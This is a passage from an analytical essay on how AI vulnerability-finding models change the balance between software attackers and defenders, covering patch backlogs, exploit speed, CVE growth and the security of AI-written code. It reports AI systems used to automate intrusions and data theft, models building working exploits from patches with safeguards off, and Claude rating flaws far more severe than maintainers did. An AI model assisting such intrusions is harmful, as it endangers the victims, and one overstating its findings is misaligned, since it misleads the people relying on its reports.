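The formula's result also depends heavily on the defender taking part. If attackers find half the flaws while a project's maintainers still find only 5 percent, the attackers are left with 475. But if the defender finds 95 percent, even an attacker who finds every flaw is left with only 50. A flaw counts as removed only once the fix reaches users. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, but only on the condition that fixes reach users.

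When both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker is left with 9.9 usable ones on average and almost certainly has at least one, which is enough if a single flaw lets them in. The average falls below one only when both sides find about 99.9 percent, and the attacker then still has a 63 percent chance of holding a usable flaw. Layered defences greatly reduce this chance. If 900 of the 1,000 flaws are in the code that displays web pages, 100 are in the sandbox, and an attacker needs one of each, the chance of holding both at 99.9 percent is about 6 percent.

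### When both sides find the same flaws

The formula assumes that a flaw the attacker finds is no more likely than any other to be on the defender's list. That is doubtful if both sides use the same model. For equal shares s, a correlation r between the two searches changes the attacker's stock to

V × s × (1 − s) × (1 − r).

Suppose attacker and defender each find half of a program's 1,000 flaws. If their searches are independent, the attacker finds 250 flaws that the defender misses. If the correlation between their findings is 0.8, that number falls to 50, and if the searches are identical, it is zero, even if both sides find few flaws. Chauvin expects attackers and defenders who run the same model on the same code to find mostly the same flaws, which would help defenders well before either search was thorough.

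Attackers can also look where defenders have not. OSS-Fuzz, a public service, tests open-source programs and reports which parts its fuzzers reach, and attackers concentrate on the rest. If this avoidance worked perfectly and each side found half the flaws, the attacker would keep all 500 of its finds, twice as many as with independent searches. If each side found 5 or 95 percent, avoidance would raise the number the attacker keeps only from 47.5 to 50.

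Defenders also gain if they get the stronger model first. A weaker model used later will tend to rediscover flaws that the stronger one has already exposed, so few of them will still be exploitable. Antipov reports that Mozilla believes early access let it find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. OpenAI is taking a similar approach by offering GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find and verify exploitable flaws, to approved partners first. This advantage lasts only until attackers get an equally good model, and it applies only to software that someone has searched by then.

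### Whether the flaws will run out

Dense search is possible only if the flaws eventually run out. Mozilla argues that they do, because people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about whether each part was correct, and because the models have so far found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. Withers (2025) takes the opposite view in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. Withers considers the flaws in sufficiently complex software "effectively inexhaustible" under current development methods, so more powerful tools will keep finding more.

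The code that exists today contains a finite number of flaws, but programmers add new ones every month. Suppose they add 20 a month and the security team finds and fixes half of all the flaws present. The number of flaws then settles at 40 at the start of each month's search, 20 left over and 20 new. If the team finds 95 percent, it settles at about 21, nearly all of them new. Better search can therefore clear the old flaws, but after that the number depends mostly on how fast new code adds them. According to Antipov, Mozilla now checks new code changes too, which could catch many of these flaws before release. Mozilla also worries that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, which would weaken its argument that the supply of flaws is finite.

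Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and techniques, has found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the programs it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos did. The estimate is based on the idea that severe flaws are often easy to spot once somebody reads the right code. Chauvin lists probable exceptions, including use-after-free errors and race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

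Firefox seems to have many of the exceptions. Of the twelve reports Mozilla made public, at least five describe use-after-free errors, two of which also involve a race condition. Mozilla chose the twelve somewhat arbitrarily, so they are a poor sample, but they suggest that 70 to 80 percent may be too high for a browser.

Later finds are a rough test of Chauvin's estimate. If Mythos Preview's 180 high-severity flaws were 70 to 80 percent of the total, between 45 and 77 remained. Firefox 159 alone fixed 108. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more unreported flaws, which Mozilla rated high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). These numbers don't refute the estimate, which covers many programs and also counts flaws people had found before Mythos, which would make the remainder larger. Some of the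 autumn's flaws may also be in code that Mozilla wrote after April. But serious flaws remained in Firefox after eight months of intensive searching.

The 81 flaws fit Chauvin's prediction that no later model will match Mythos, which found 271 in its first evaluation alone, but they also show that a new model can still find serious flaws in a heavily searched program. Results on OpenAI's own tests are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that two models in the GPT-5.6 series scored higher than the older GPT-5.5-Cyber on a test of finding flaws. However, the test also gives points for a working demonstration and a well-written report, so a model could improve its score without finding more flaws.

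A better way to estimate the total number of flaws in a program is the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one search finds 200 flaws and a second, independent search finds 100, of which 80 were also in the first. The first search then probably found about four-fifths of all the flaws, so the program contains about 250. The true total would probably be higher, because models tend to notice the same easy flaws. Mozilla could make this calculation if it kept the duplicates that its staff now remove, but a list of only new flaws, such as OpenAI's 81, is not enough because it omits the overlap between searches.

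### The cost of searching everything

A defender may know how to search thoroughly for vulnerabilities but be unable to afford it. Most security software costs little to run once written, so defenders can use it everywhere. Withers points out that the best AI models cost a significant amount each time they run and do better the longer they run. The defender's costs therefore grow with the attack surface, while an attacker can choose a small part of it and search that intensively.

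For illustration, suppose the program with 1,000 flaws has 10,000 equal parts, and a thorough search costs $100 a part and finds every flaw there. The defender pays $1 million to search the whole program. If the defender searches nothing, an attacker has to search ten parts on average to find a flaw, which costs $1,000.

| Parts the defender searches | Defender's cost | Attacker's cost per usable flaw |
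|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $2,000 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $20,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $100,000 |

The attacker doesn't know which parts the defender has searched, so it spends most of its money searching clean code. Even so, in the last row, the defender spends nearly ten times as much as the attacker. Searching half the program is especially poor value for the defender because it only doubles the attacker's cost.

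Withers's asymmetry is therefore real, but it matters less for a product like Firefox than for an organisation with custom software. Mozilla pays for one search and the fixes protect everybody who installs them, while every attacker who wants a private supply of flaws has to pay for a separate search. A hospital with a custom booking system has to pay for the whole search itself. After one full pass, defenders can also search only the code that has changed, at least until a better model makes another full pass worthwhile.

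Falling prices also help the defender. Withers reports that the price of a given level of AI capability has dropped at least tenfold a year since 2020, which would cut the cost of the million-dollar search to $100,000 after a year. The attacker's costs would fall equally, but the defender gains more if a limited budget had prevented a full search. DARPA put the average cost of a task in the AI Cyber Challenge at about $152, so some automatic search and repair was already cheap in 2025.

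Newer models may restart the race, because developers still launch their best models at high prices. Withers accepts that AI currently tends to help defenders on the margin, but says the cost problem could reverse this. Whether it does depends on how much more a very expensive search finds than a cheap one. If most severe flaws are as easy to spot as Chauvin thinks, a cheap search will find most of them, and the richest attacker will gain little by spending more. Heavy spending might be worthwhile for finding flaws like the browser ones that depend on timing.

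### Catching intruders in live networks

A bank runs a lot of software that other companies wrote, and it can't search most of that software for flaws or repair it. Its security staff mainly watch the network for signs of intrusion. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that AI helps most with this monitoring when the stakes are highest.

In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) distinguishes deception from detection. An intruder has to get in and change things without being detected by the defender. Language models are good at recognising patterns but struggle to produce original and deceptive work. Maschmeyer therefore expects automation to let attackers attempt more with fewer people, without making each attempt much more effective.

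In Maschmeyer's theory, an attack has four steps: finding a flaw, developing an exploit, manipulating the victim's systems and producing the intended effect. AI is most useful in the first step, then becomes less useful with each later step, and the risk of failure rises. Automation makes defenders both more efficient and more effective. Organisations with more to lose are usually larger, and their larger networks generate more data, which generally improves AI detection. The difference in how much automation helps each side, which Maschmeyer calls the Automation Gap, therefore widens as the stakes rise.

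More data may not lead to better defence, because a larger network also produces more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags one event in a million, a network with 10 million events a day produces 10 false alarms a day, and one with a billion produces 1,000. The larger organisation has an advantage only if its detector is much more accurate or it has many more people to check the alarms. Early reports from users, which predate the current models, were mixed. Withers cites Microsoft's finding that its Security Copilot made security staff faster and more accurate, but also a senior Pentagon security official who in March 2024 was still looking for good uses of AI in cyber defence.

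Maschmeyer tests the theory on three cases from 2025 and 2026:

- **XBOW**, an AI system from a start-up of the same name, reached the top of the rankings on HackerOne, a website where researchers report flaws, in June 2025. It had submitted nearly 1,000, but a security researcher who examined its profile found many of them basic.
- **A Chinese state-sponsored group** used Claude in 2025 to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in attacks on about 30 targets. Only a few succeeded. The group relied almost entirely on known, open-source tools, which well-equipped defenders can recognise, and Claude sometimes invented login details.
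- **A small group of hacktivists** used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government in a breach that became public in February 2026. They had to guide Claude with more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, human hackers had taken more than 15 times as much data from the same government.

The Chinese case supports the theory only for an attacker who needs one particular victim. For a group that would be happy with any of the 30, a few successes may be well worth the small amount of human work. The result is also hard to judge without knowing how often human teams fail against similar targets.

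Maschmeyer concedes that the Mexican case is a stronger challenge. But because the attackers were few and had limited resources, he places it at the low end of cyber conflict, where the theory expects AI to help attackers most. Yet the victim was a national government, so if the defender's size and stakes determine how much AI helps defence, this attack should count as a hard one. The theory needs a rule for cases where a small attacker targets a large defender, because without one it can fit almost any outcome.

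Events since April 2026 have weakened the claim about exploits. Chauvin writes that models mostly failed to write exploits for real targets at the start of the year, and that Mythos Preview was very good at writing them. In November, EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, and developed 948 working exploits that give an intruder greater control of a machine. Maschmeyer regards the weaknesses of language models as intrinsic and expects the theory to fail only if a different kind of AI replaces them. But GPT-6 Cyber belongs to the same line of language models, so their weakness at developing exploits was evidently not intrinsic.

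This evidence does less to weaken the claim about deception. An exploit that works on a test machine may still set off an alarm in a bank, and 948 exploits do not show whether a model can stay hidden for weeks. Withers gives a reason to expect models to get better at this too. Human operators usually direct an intrusion over a communication link, and defenders can spot that traffic. In the SolarWinds intrusion, finding and redirecting it was central to stopping the intruders. Software that could make its own decisions inside the victim's network would need the link much less, so defenders would lose one of their best clues.

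Withers and Maschmeyer also draw opposite conclusions from AI's mistakes. Maschmeyer argues that if an AI invents a password, it can ruin a delicate operation. Withers argues that mistakes are worse for defenders, because attackers who don't mind collateral damage are better able to tolerate them. Each is probably right about a different kind of attacker. A spy agency that needs to remain inside one ministry can't risk a blunder, while a criminal gang with thousands of potential victims can try the next one. Defenders can tolerate few mistakes against either kind, since a system that wrongly cuts off a hospital's laboratory does harm itself.

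Chauvin disagrees more fundamentally, and expects live intrusions to favour attackers for a long time, even after defenders have found most of the flaws and made exploits scarce. But Chauvin is mainly concerned about the many targets with weak defences, and Maschmeyer also expects AI to make things worse for organisations that can't afford advanced protection. So they disagree mainly about well-defended organisations. The public cases don't settle this, because victims and attackers both have reasons to keep quiet.

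Maschmeyer's prediction also assumes that both sides adopt AI and that organisations promptly fix the flaws it finds, although bureaucracy often slows them down.

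## From a published fix to a protected system

Project Glasswing found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate a website uses to prove its identity, so a fake bank site could have looked genuine. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). But a device with the old version stays vulnerable until its manufacturer includes the fix in an update and the owner installs it.

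A flaw like this goes through six steps and can get stuck at any of them:

1. A model finds a possible flaw, which is now the fast part.
2. People check it. Six outside security firms reproduce Glasswing's findings, judge how serious they are and write reports. Anthropic says this human review limits the pace of the whole process.
3. The finder tells the maintainers privately. By convention, the details become public 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.
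4. The maintainers write, test and release a patch. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.
5. Companies that use the code in their own products add the patch to their own updates.
6. The owner of each system installs the update.

Anthropic publishes counts for the first four steps. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the wording of the project's May dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

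| Glasswing findings in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports and released about three patches a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

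The real backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them, and maintainers may decide that some real bugs aren't worth fixing. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some are false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the November totals leave out duplicates that earlier totals included.

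Outsiders have struggled to check these numbers. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and complained that Anthropic withheld the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared two of Anthropic's records in late August. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger of individual findings listed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. The backlog is therefore less alarming than Claude's ratings suggest.

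Companies fix flaws much faster when the code is their own. Anthropic reports that customers of its code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers.

### What a patch gives away

Until a patch is published, an attacker has to find the flaw independently. The patch reveals the flaw, but developing an exploit from it used to take scarce experts weeks. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

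Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how far AI shortens this work. At Anthropic, they gave several Claude models 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs web-page code. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for eight, the first in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a public model that they tested with its safeguards off, built two working exploits.

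Mythos Preview was also tested on 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. It triggered 18 of the patched flaws and built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 percent of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11.

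Attackers need more than a working exploit to break into a system. The Firefox tests ran the engine by itself, so an attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox, and the Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. Attackers also have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But attacks can still follow quickly. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI research agent found and that became public in February. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days, and five more within a week. Its researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI on patches than to search for new zero-days.

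Even people who install updates immediately can be exposed. Firefox's source code is public, and the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied appeared there a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. This delay comes before the patch gap starts, so measures of how quickly users install updates don't include it. Mozilla has since moved its minor releases from monthly to roughly weekly. If fixes arrive evenly and each goes into the next release, that change cuts the average wait from about 15 days to three or four.

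Publishing a patch increases the danger for anyone who doesn't install it. Suppose attackers have a 5 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw on their own, and a 60 percent chance once a patch reveals it. A system that never updates becomes 12 times as likely to face a working exploit. If all systems count equally, the patch does more good than harm only if more than about 92 percent of them install it before attackers have a working exploit.

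Keeping a flaw quiet is a worse option if AI also helps attackers find it without seeing the patch. If their chance of doing so rises from 5 to 40 percent, publishing the patch reduces the number of systems at risk once more than a third of systems install it. Better AI search therefore strengthens the case for publishing patches, although systems that don't install them are still worse off.

### A hundred thousand entries

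Organisations usually learn about flaws from the CVE catalogue, which is growing faster than forecasters expected. In February, FIRST, an association of security response teams, predicted about 59,427 new entries for 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). It raised its estimate to roughly 66,000 at mid-year (APNIC, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch*, 2026). The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, and another tracker had 97,664 the next morning (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). The total for all of 2025 was 48,150.

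Part of the growth comes from changes in who publishes entries. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributed nearly all the excess over the forecast up to April to two organisations that had greatly expanded their reporting. Gamblin, who helped make the forecast, put that excess at 46 percent, but measured it against a February forecast of 43,757. FIRST's published median was much higher, and the mid-year revision raised that median by only about 10 percent. By November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck was crediting AI search with most of the new entries, though Glasswing directly accounted for only 442 of them, about half a percent.

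The additional flaws vary in severity. Trend Micro (2026) found that the share rated critical had roughly halved as the total grew. If the total doubles while the critical share halves, the number of critical flaws stays the same. But Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high and critical flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June, 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The number of serious flaws disclosed in important products has therefore risen sharply, even though the average new flaw may matter less.

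An entry is not much use until someone analyses it. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as severity scores and affected products. Submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were a third higher than a year earlier. In April, NIST decided that it would no longer analyse every entry. Many scanning tools compare an organisation's software versions with such databases, so an incomplete entry can leave a vulnerable system off the repair list. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set out a framework for improving the data.

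Even when entries are complete, staff have too much to install. Chauvin says organisations commonly have backlogs of tens of thousands of unfixed flaws across their machines, and Microsoft expects its releases to keep growing for some time. Administrators therefore have to choose which fixes to install first. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends considering evidence of exploitation, exposure and business impact as well as severity. SANS (2026) prioritised Microsoft's August updates in a similar way, starting with a flaw that attackers were already using, followed by those whose details were public.

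AI makes it harder to predict which flaws attackers will use next. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for at least one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Defenders who rely on ratings based on what human experts find difficult may delay the wrong patches.

### Systems that update late or never

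Firefox downloads fixes in the background and needs only a restart, and many phones work similarly. A factory controller or a hospital scanner may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown, or for its manufacturer to approve the change. Large organisations often test updates first, because a bad one can do serious damage, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. Some connected devices cannot receive updates, and some programs remain in use after their developers have abandoned them.

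Faster exploits affect these systems differently. The next table gives the average number of days a machine stays vulnerable after an exploit exists, assuming the same percentage of unpatched machines updates each day.

| How quickly machines update | Exploit ready after 30 days | Exploit ready after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% within a week | Almost 0 days | 2 days |
| Half within 60 days | 61 days | 86 days |
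| Never | Until retirement | Until retirement |

The fast group loses its near-complete protection, but the slow group gains more days of exposure, about 24 per machine compared with two in the fast group. A month's difference hardly matters for a device that will never receive the patch. Its risk depends more on how many of its flaws become public and how easy they are to exploit.

Attackers keep trying old flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows that the flaws they tried against decoy systems in the first week of September 2026 included ones from 2017 in web software, from 2018 in Fortinet's network equipment and from 2019 in Citrix's. Attackers evidently still consider these flaws worth trying, but attempts on decoys don't show how many real systems remain vulnerable.

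AI could also help with the delays. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier suggests testing patches on an AI-generated copy of an organisation's systems, which would make it safer to install them quickly. He is less confident that AI can repair flaws as easily as it finds them, because a repair requires a broader understanding of the system. For old software that nobody can patch, he proposes AI filters that block attacks before they reach it. A filter would help protect the clinic's unmaintained appointment system, if someone there could run it.

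### Why attackers exploit so few flaws

In 2025, CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited, while about 4,000 new flaws, roughly 17 times as many, were rated critical. Chauvin assumes that critical flaws are good ones to exploit and concludes from this gap that attackers mostly lacked the time to exploit more of them. If so, AI that writes exploits with little human effort should let attackers exploit the rest.

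CISA's list can include older flaws and flaws with lower ratings, so fewer than 240 of the year's 4,000 critical flaws are on it. Other lists give very different totals. Google counted 127 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in 2025, while Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues, shows 674 new listings in the first eight months of 2026. The factor of 17 is therefore very rough, but by every count, most published flaws have no known attack.

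Lack of time is also only one possible explanation. Grossman (2026), in *Mythos Preview vs VM Reality*, argues that criminals who want money already have more exposed targets and working exploits than they need. They reuse a small set of reliable flaws, so finding more mainly creates work for defenders. Grossman writes for Root Evidence, which offers a scanning product, and the argument doesn't cover spies who need to get into one particular network.

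These explanations lead to different predictions. If attackers lacked only the time to write exploits, the share of flaws that are exploited should rise as AI makes exploits quicker to write. If they already had all the exploits they wanted, the number of exploited flaws should stay about the same and the share should fall.

So far, neither has happened. Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, a monthly pace about two-thirds higher than in 2025. New CVE entries ran about 80 percent above their 2025 pace over the same months. VulnCheck finds that the share of entries that are exploited has stayed at about 1.4 percent. At that rate, 100,000 entries would include about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with about 670 in 2025.

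This is still an early test of Chauvin's prediction, because attackers have had little time to use the autumn's disclosures and Anthropic initially kept Mythos Preview from the public. If AI search adds many minor flaws that nobody would bother to exploit, the exploited share of all published flaws could also stay stable while the exploited share of serious flaws rises. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE entries.

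The number of exploited flaws can also rise without more breaches. If a gang breaks into the same 50 companies through a new flaw instead of an old one, it adds to the number of exploited flaws but not the number of victims. Breaches increase if the new flaw lets attackers into systems they couldn't enter before, or if the gang can handle more victims.

Grossman's argument is weakest on this last point. If criminals have more targets than they can process, they too are short of time, though for carrying out intrusions rather than writing exploits. Grossman expects AI to bring only modest gains in the later stages of an attack, whereas Chauvin expects large ones, and patch counts don't show which of them is right.

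### How long the exposure lasts

Chauvin expects a difficult transition in 2026 and 2027, followed by safer software as developers search new code for vulnerabilities before they release it. Google Cloud's chief operating officer similarly predicts a "critical window of risk" before code eventually becomes harder to exploit than ever (deSouza, 2026, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*).

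For a system that receives updates, the average number of publicly known flaws that remain unpatched equals the number of patches released per month multiplied by the average number of months taken to install them. With 30 patches a month and a delay of half a month, 15 flaws are open on average. If AI search raises the number of patches to 300 a month, 150 are open with the same delay. Once the old flaws run out and the rate returns to 30, the average falls back to 15 rather than zero, because each newly fixed flaw stays open on the system until the patch is installed.

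The length of the surge depends on how many old flaws there are. In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, Aggarwal and Singh estimate this number from two equally thorough searches, where the flaws found in the first are removed before the second begins. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, the original number is about n₁² / (n₁ − n₂). In their invented example, the first search finds 800 flaws and the second finds 720, which implies 8,000 original flaws. Each search removes a tenth of the remaining flaws, so clearing 90 percent would take about 22 searches. Each round of patches would also create a new set of n-days for people who update slowly.

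A device that never updates has a fixed number of flaws, because later releases can't add any to its code. But whenever developers patch code that the device shares with newer products, they reveal another of its flaws. The number of publicly known flaws in the device can only grow, and it peaks when the search of the old code is complete, just as newer products become safest. Its owner can reduce the danger only by replacing the device, disconnecting it or putting some other protection in front of it.

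## How AI-written code changes the number of flaws

Searching and patching deal with flaws in code that already exists. Meanwhile, developers keep adding new code, and AI models now write much of it. The effect on exposure depends on four factors:

reachable unfixed flaws = code in use × flaws per line × share attackers can reach × share not yet fixed

Suppose a company runs a million lines of code with one flaw per 2,000 lines, or 500 flaws. Attackers can reach a fifth of them, and the company has not yet fixed 30 percent of those, so 30 are open to attack. If AI tools triple the amount of code and the other factors stay the same, the number rises to 90. Flaws per line must then fall by two-thirds to bring the number back to 30. If the amount of code grows by a factor of k, keeping the number constant requires cutting flaws per line by a fraction of 1 − 1/k, which is 90 percent for tenfold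 growth.

That fall is harder to achieve than it sounds because it is an average over old and new code. The original million lines still contain 500 flaws, so the two million new lines would have to contain none to keep the total at 500. If the new code has half as many flaws per line as the old, it still adds 500, and the company can prevent an increase only by removing every flaw from the old code. Safer new code slows the growth in flaws, but the total falls only if somebody fixes or retires old code.

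### How much code AI writes

AI writes roughly half of the new code in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*. This share doesn't show how much the total has grown. The amount of new code each year would roughly double if employees still wrote as much as before, but it wouldn't grow at all if AI only wrote lines they would otherwise have written.

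In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for AI-written files in the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The share of files their detector flagged ranged from 25 percent in Java to 45 percent in TypeScript. But it classified only 72 percent of test files of known origin correctly, and the published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 29 percent of the human-written ones. At that error rate, it would have flagged more than 25 percent of the Java files even if people had written all of them. Correcting for the detector's errors lowers the TypeScript figure to about 39 percent. The detector may make fewer mistakes on real projects, since it flagged only about 19 percent of files in Java, C and similar languages in early 2023. The study is better evidence that AI use differs between languages than of how much code AI writes.

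In vibe coding, a person describes an application and an AI agent writes the code, which the person often doesn't read. Lovable, a vibe-coding platform, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026 (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*). Nobody has counted how many of these users know anything about security, but the platform is designed for people who can't program.

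Many of these applications never reach the internet. Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications written almost entirely by AI agents, and 11 percent of the web applications among them were publicly accessible. If the share is the same for Lovable, about 11,000 new applications go online each day. The number could well be lower, because the researchers left out the smallest and least documented projects.

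### Whether newer models write safer code

Veracode, which sells code scanners, has tested models repeatedly since 2025. Its 80 tasks ask for ordinary functions and don't mention security. Veracode then checks the code for four kinds of flaw:

- **Weak cryptography** is encryption that attackers can break.
- **SQL injection** lets a visitor's input run as a database command.
- **Cross-site scripting** lets a stranger's text run as code in another visitor's browser.
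- **Log injection** lets a visitor forge entries in a program's records.

Veracode (2026) announced in October that the average pass rate had reached 62 percent, which it called the first meaningful gain since the tests began. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the results for each kind of flaw with those from July.

| Share of tasks passed | July 2026 | October 2026 |
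|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |
| Simple average of the four | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| Published overall average | 56% | 62% |

The published average rose by six points, but the simple average of the four rows rose by only about one. Vonk could not find an explanation for the difference. In July, the averages for large, medium and small models were also below the overall 56 percent, so the breakdowns probably cover a different set of models or use different weights. If they include older models, they understate the progress of the new ones. The overall averages for July and October are also not directly comparable, because the first covered 11 models and the second covered 18.

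The best score has barely changed in a year. Veracode (2025) reported 72 percent for GPT-5 Mini, and the October announcement a year later reports 73 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. The announcement gives the previous high as 68 percent, despite the earlier 72 percent result.

Models do well where there is a standard safe way to write the code. There is usually one for preventing cross-site scripting, which may be why the models' scores on it are starting to rise. To prevent log injection, a programmer has to follow a visitor's input through the whole application, and the models have shown no improvement at this.

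Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents larger jobs in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They took 150 real flaws in existing software and removed the code around each one. One version of the task removed only the affected functions, another removed whole files, and a third removed a large part of the program. The agent had to write the missing code from a description of what the code should do, which left out security. For instance, one description explained what a command for attaching a storage drive must do, but not how to stop a user from slipping in other commands. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a real attack succeeded against it.

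Six leading agents produced working code in 74 to 91 percent of the 450 tasks. Their code both worked and resisted the attack in only 16 to 25 percent, with Claude Fable 5 doing best. Agents that took more steps did not write safer code. The six agents almost never avoided flaws that depended on a rule they hadn't been told, such as who may see which records.

Wu and colleagues deliberately chose places where human programmers had made a mistake, and favoured difficult ones, so these results don't mean that three-quarters of AI-written code is insecure. The original programmers would have scored zero on the same test. To find out whether AI is worse than people, someone would have to give the same tasks to new human programmers.

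In July, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* on a smaller test with similar results. Ilya Kabanov, a researcher funded by the security company Checkmarx, tried four models on 200 tasks. The models solved 83 to 95 percent of the tasks, compared with 44 to 61 percent for an earlier generation, but only 24 to 36 percent of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw in question. This kind of progress can increase exposure, since people publish flawed code that they would have thrown away if it didn't run.

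Developers of AI models may be able to directly reduce the flaws in AI-written code. *SecureVibe* (2026) traces much of the problem to agents that don't plan or test for security requirements unless somebody states them. Training agents to plan and test for unstated requirements made their code more secure and improved their general coding.

### Flaws in published code

Studies of published code find much lower rates than the tests, partly because most files contain no code in which these flaws could occur. Schreiber and Tippe (*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, 2025) examined 7,703 GitHub files credited to an AI tool, usually ChatGPT. About 12 percent contained a recognisable flaw, but 39 percent of the files they collected were documentation. If those are among the 7,703 and contain no flaws, about 20 percent of the remaining files contained one. In Python code by GitHub Copilot,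 they found one flaw per 1,739 lines, which is close to the density in the invented company above.

Whole applications look worse, because a single flaw anywhere counts against them. Deng and colleagues audited 200 publicly accessible vibe-coded applications and found 1,186 flaws, about six per application. They found at least one flaw in 91 percent of the applications, and two-thirds of the flaws were of high or critical severity. Many let visitors see or do things they shouldn't have been able to. One application, made for a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information.

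The search was unusually thorough. Two AI agents audited each application twice with different instructions, producing 11,150 reports, and the researchers used AI and human reviewers to remove duplicates and false alarms. Such an audit would also find flaws in many human-written applications, and the study included none for comparison. But the researchers tested suspected flaws with harmless probes of the live applications, so the 91 percent figure is good evidence that most of these applications were unsafe to put online.

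A third approach starts from known flaws and checks whether they came from AI-written code. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* searched 46,831 security advisories from May 2025 to March 2026 and linked 78 CVE entries to AI-written code. The monthly number rose from 6 in January to 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

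The total is certainly too low, because many projects leave no trace of the AI tools they used. Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, estimated in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the real number was five to ten times as high. That would still be less than 2 percent of the advisories. But the CVE catalogue mainly covers widely installed software, so it would rarely include a booking application that one clinic made for itself.

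Wang and colleagues attribute more than three-quarters of the flaws in their sample of CVE-related code to people. AI wrote a larger share of the flawed code than of the fixes in every language, by 0.4 percentage points in Rust and 7.6 in C#. They treat this gap as a sign that AI does more harm than good, but it would also appear if developers preferred to write security fixes themselves. The tool used to detect AI-written code is also too unreliable for the smaller differences to mean much.

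### Safer applications before the AI boom

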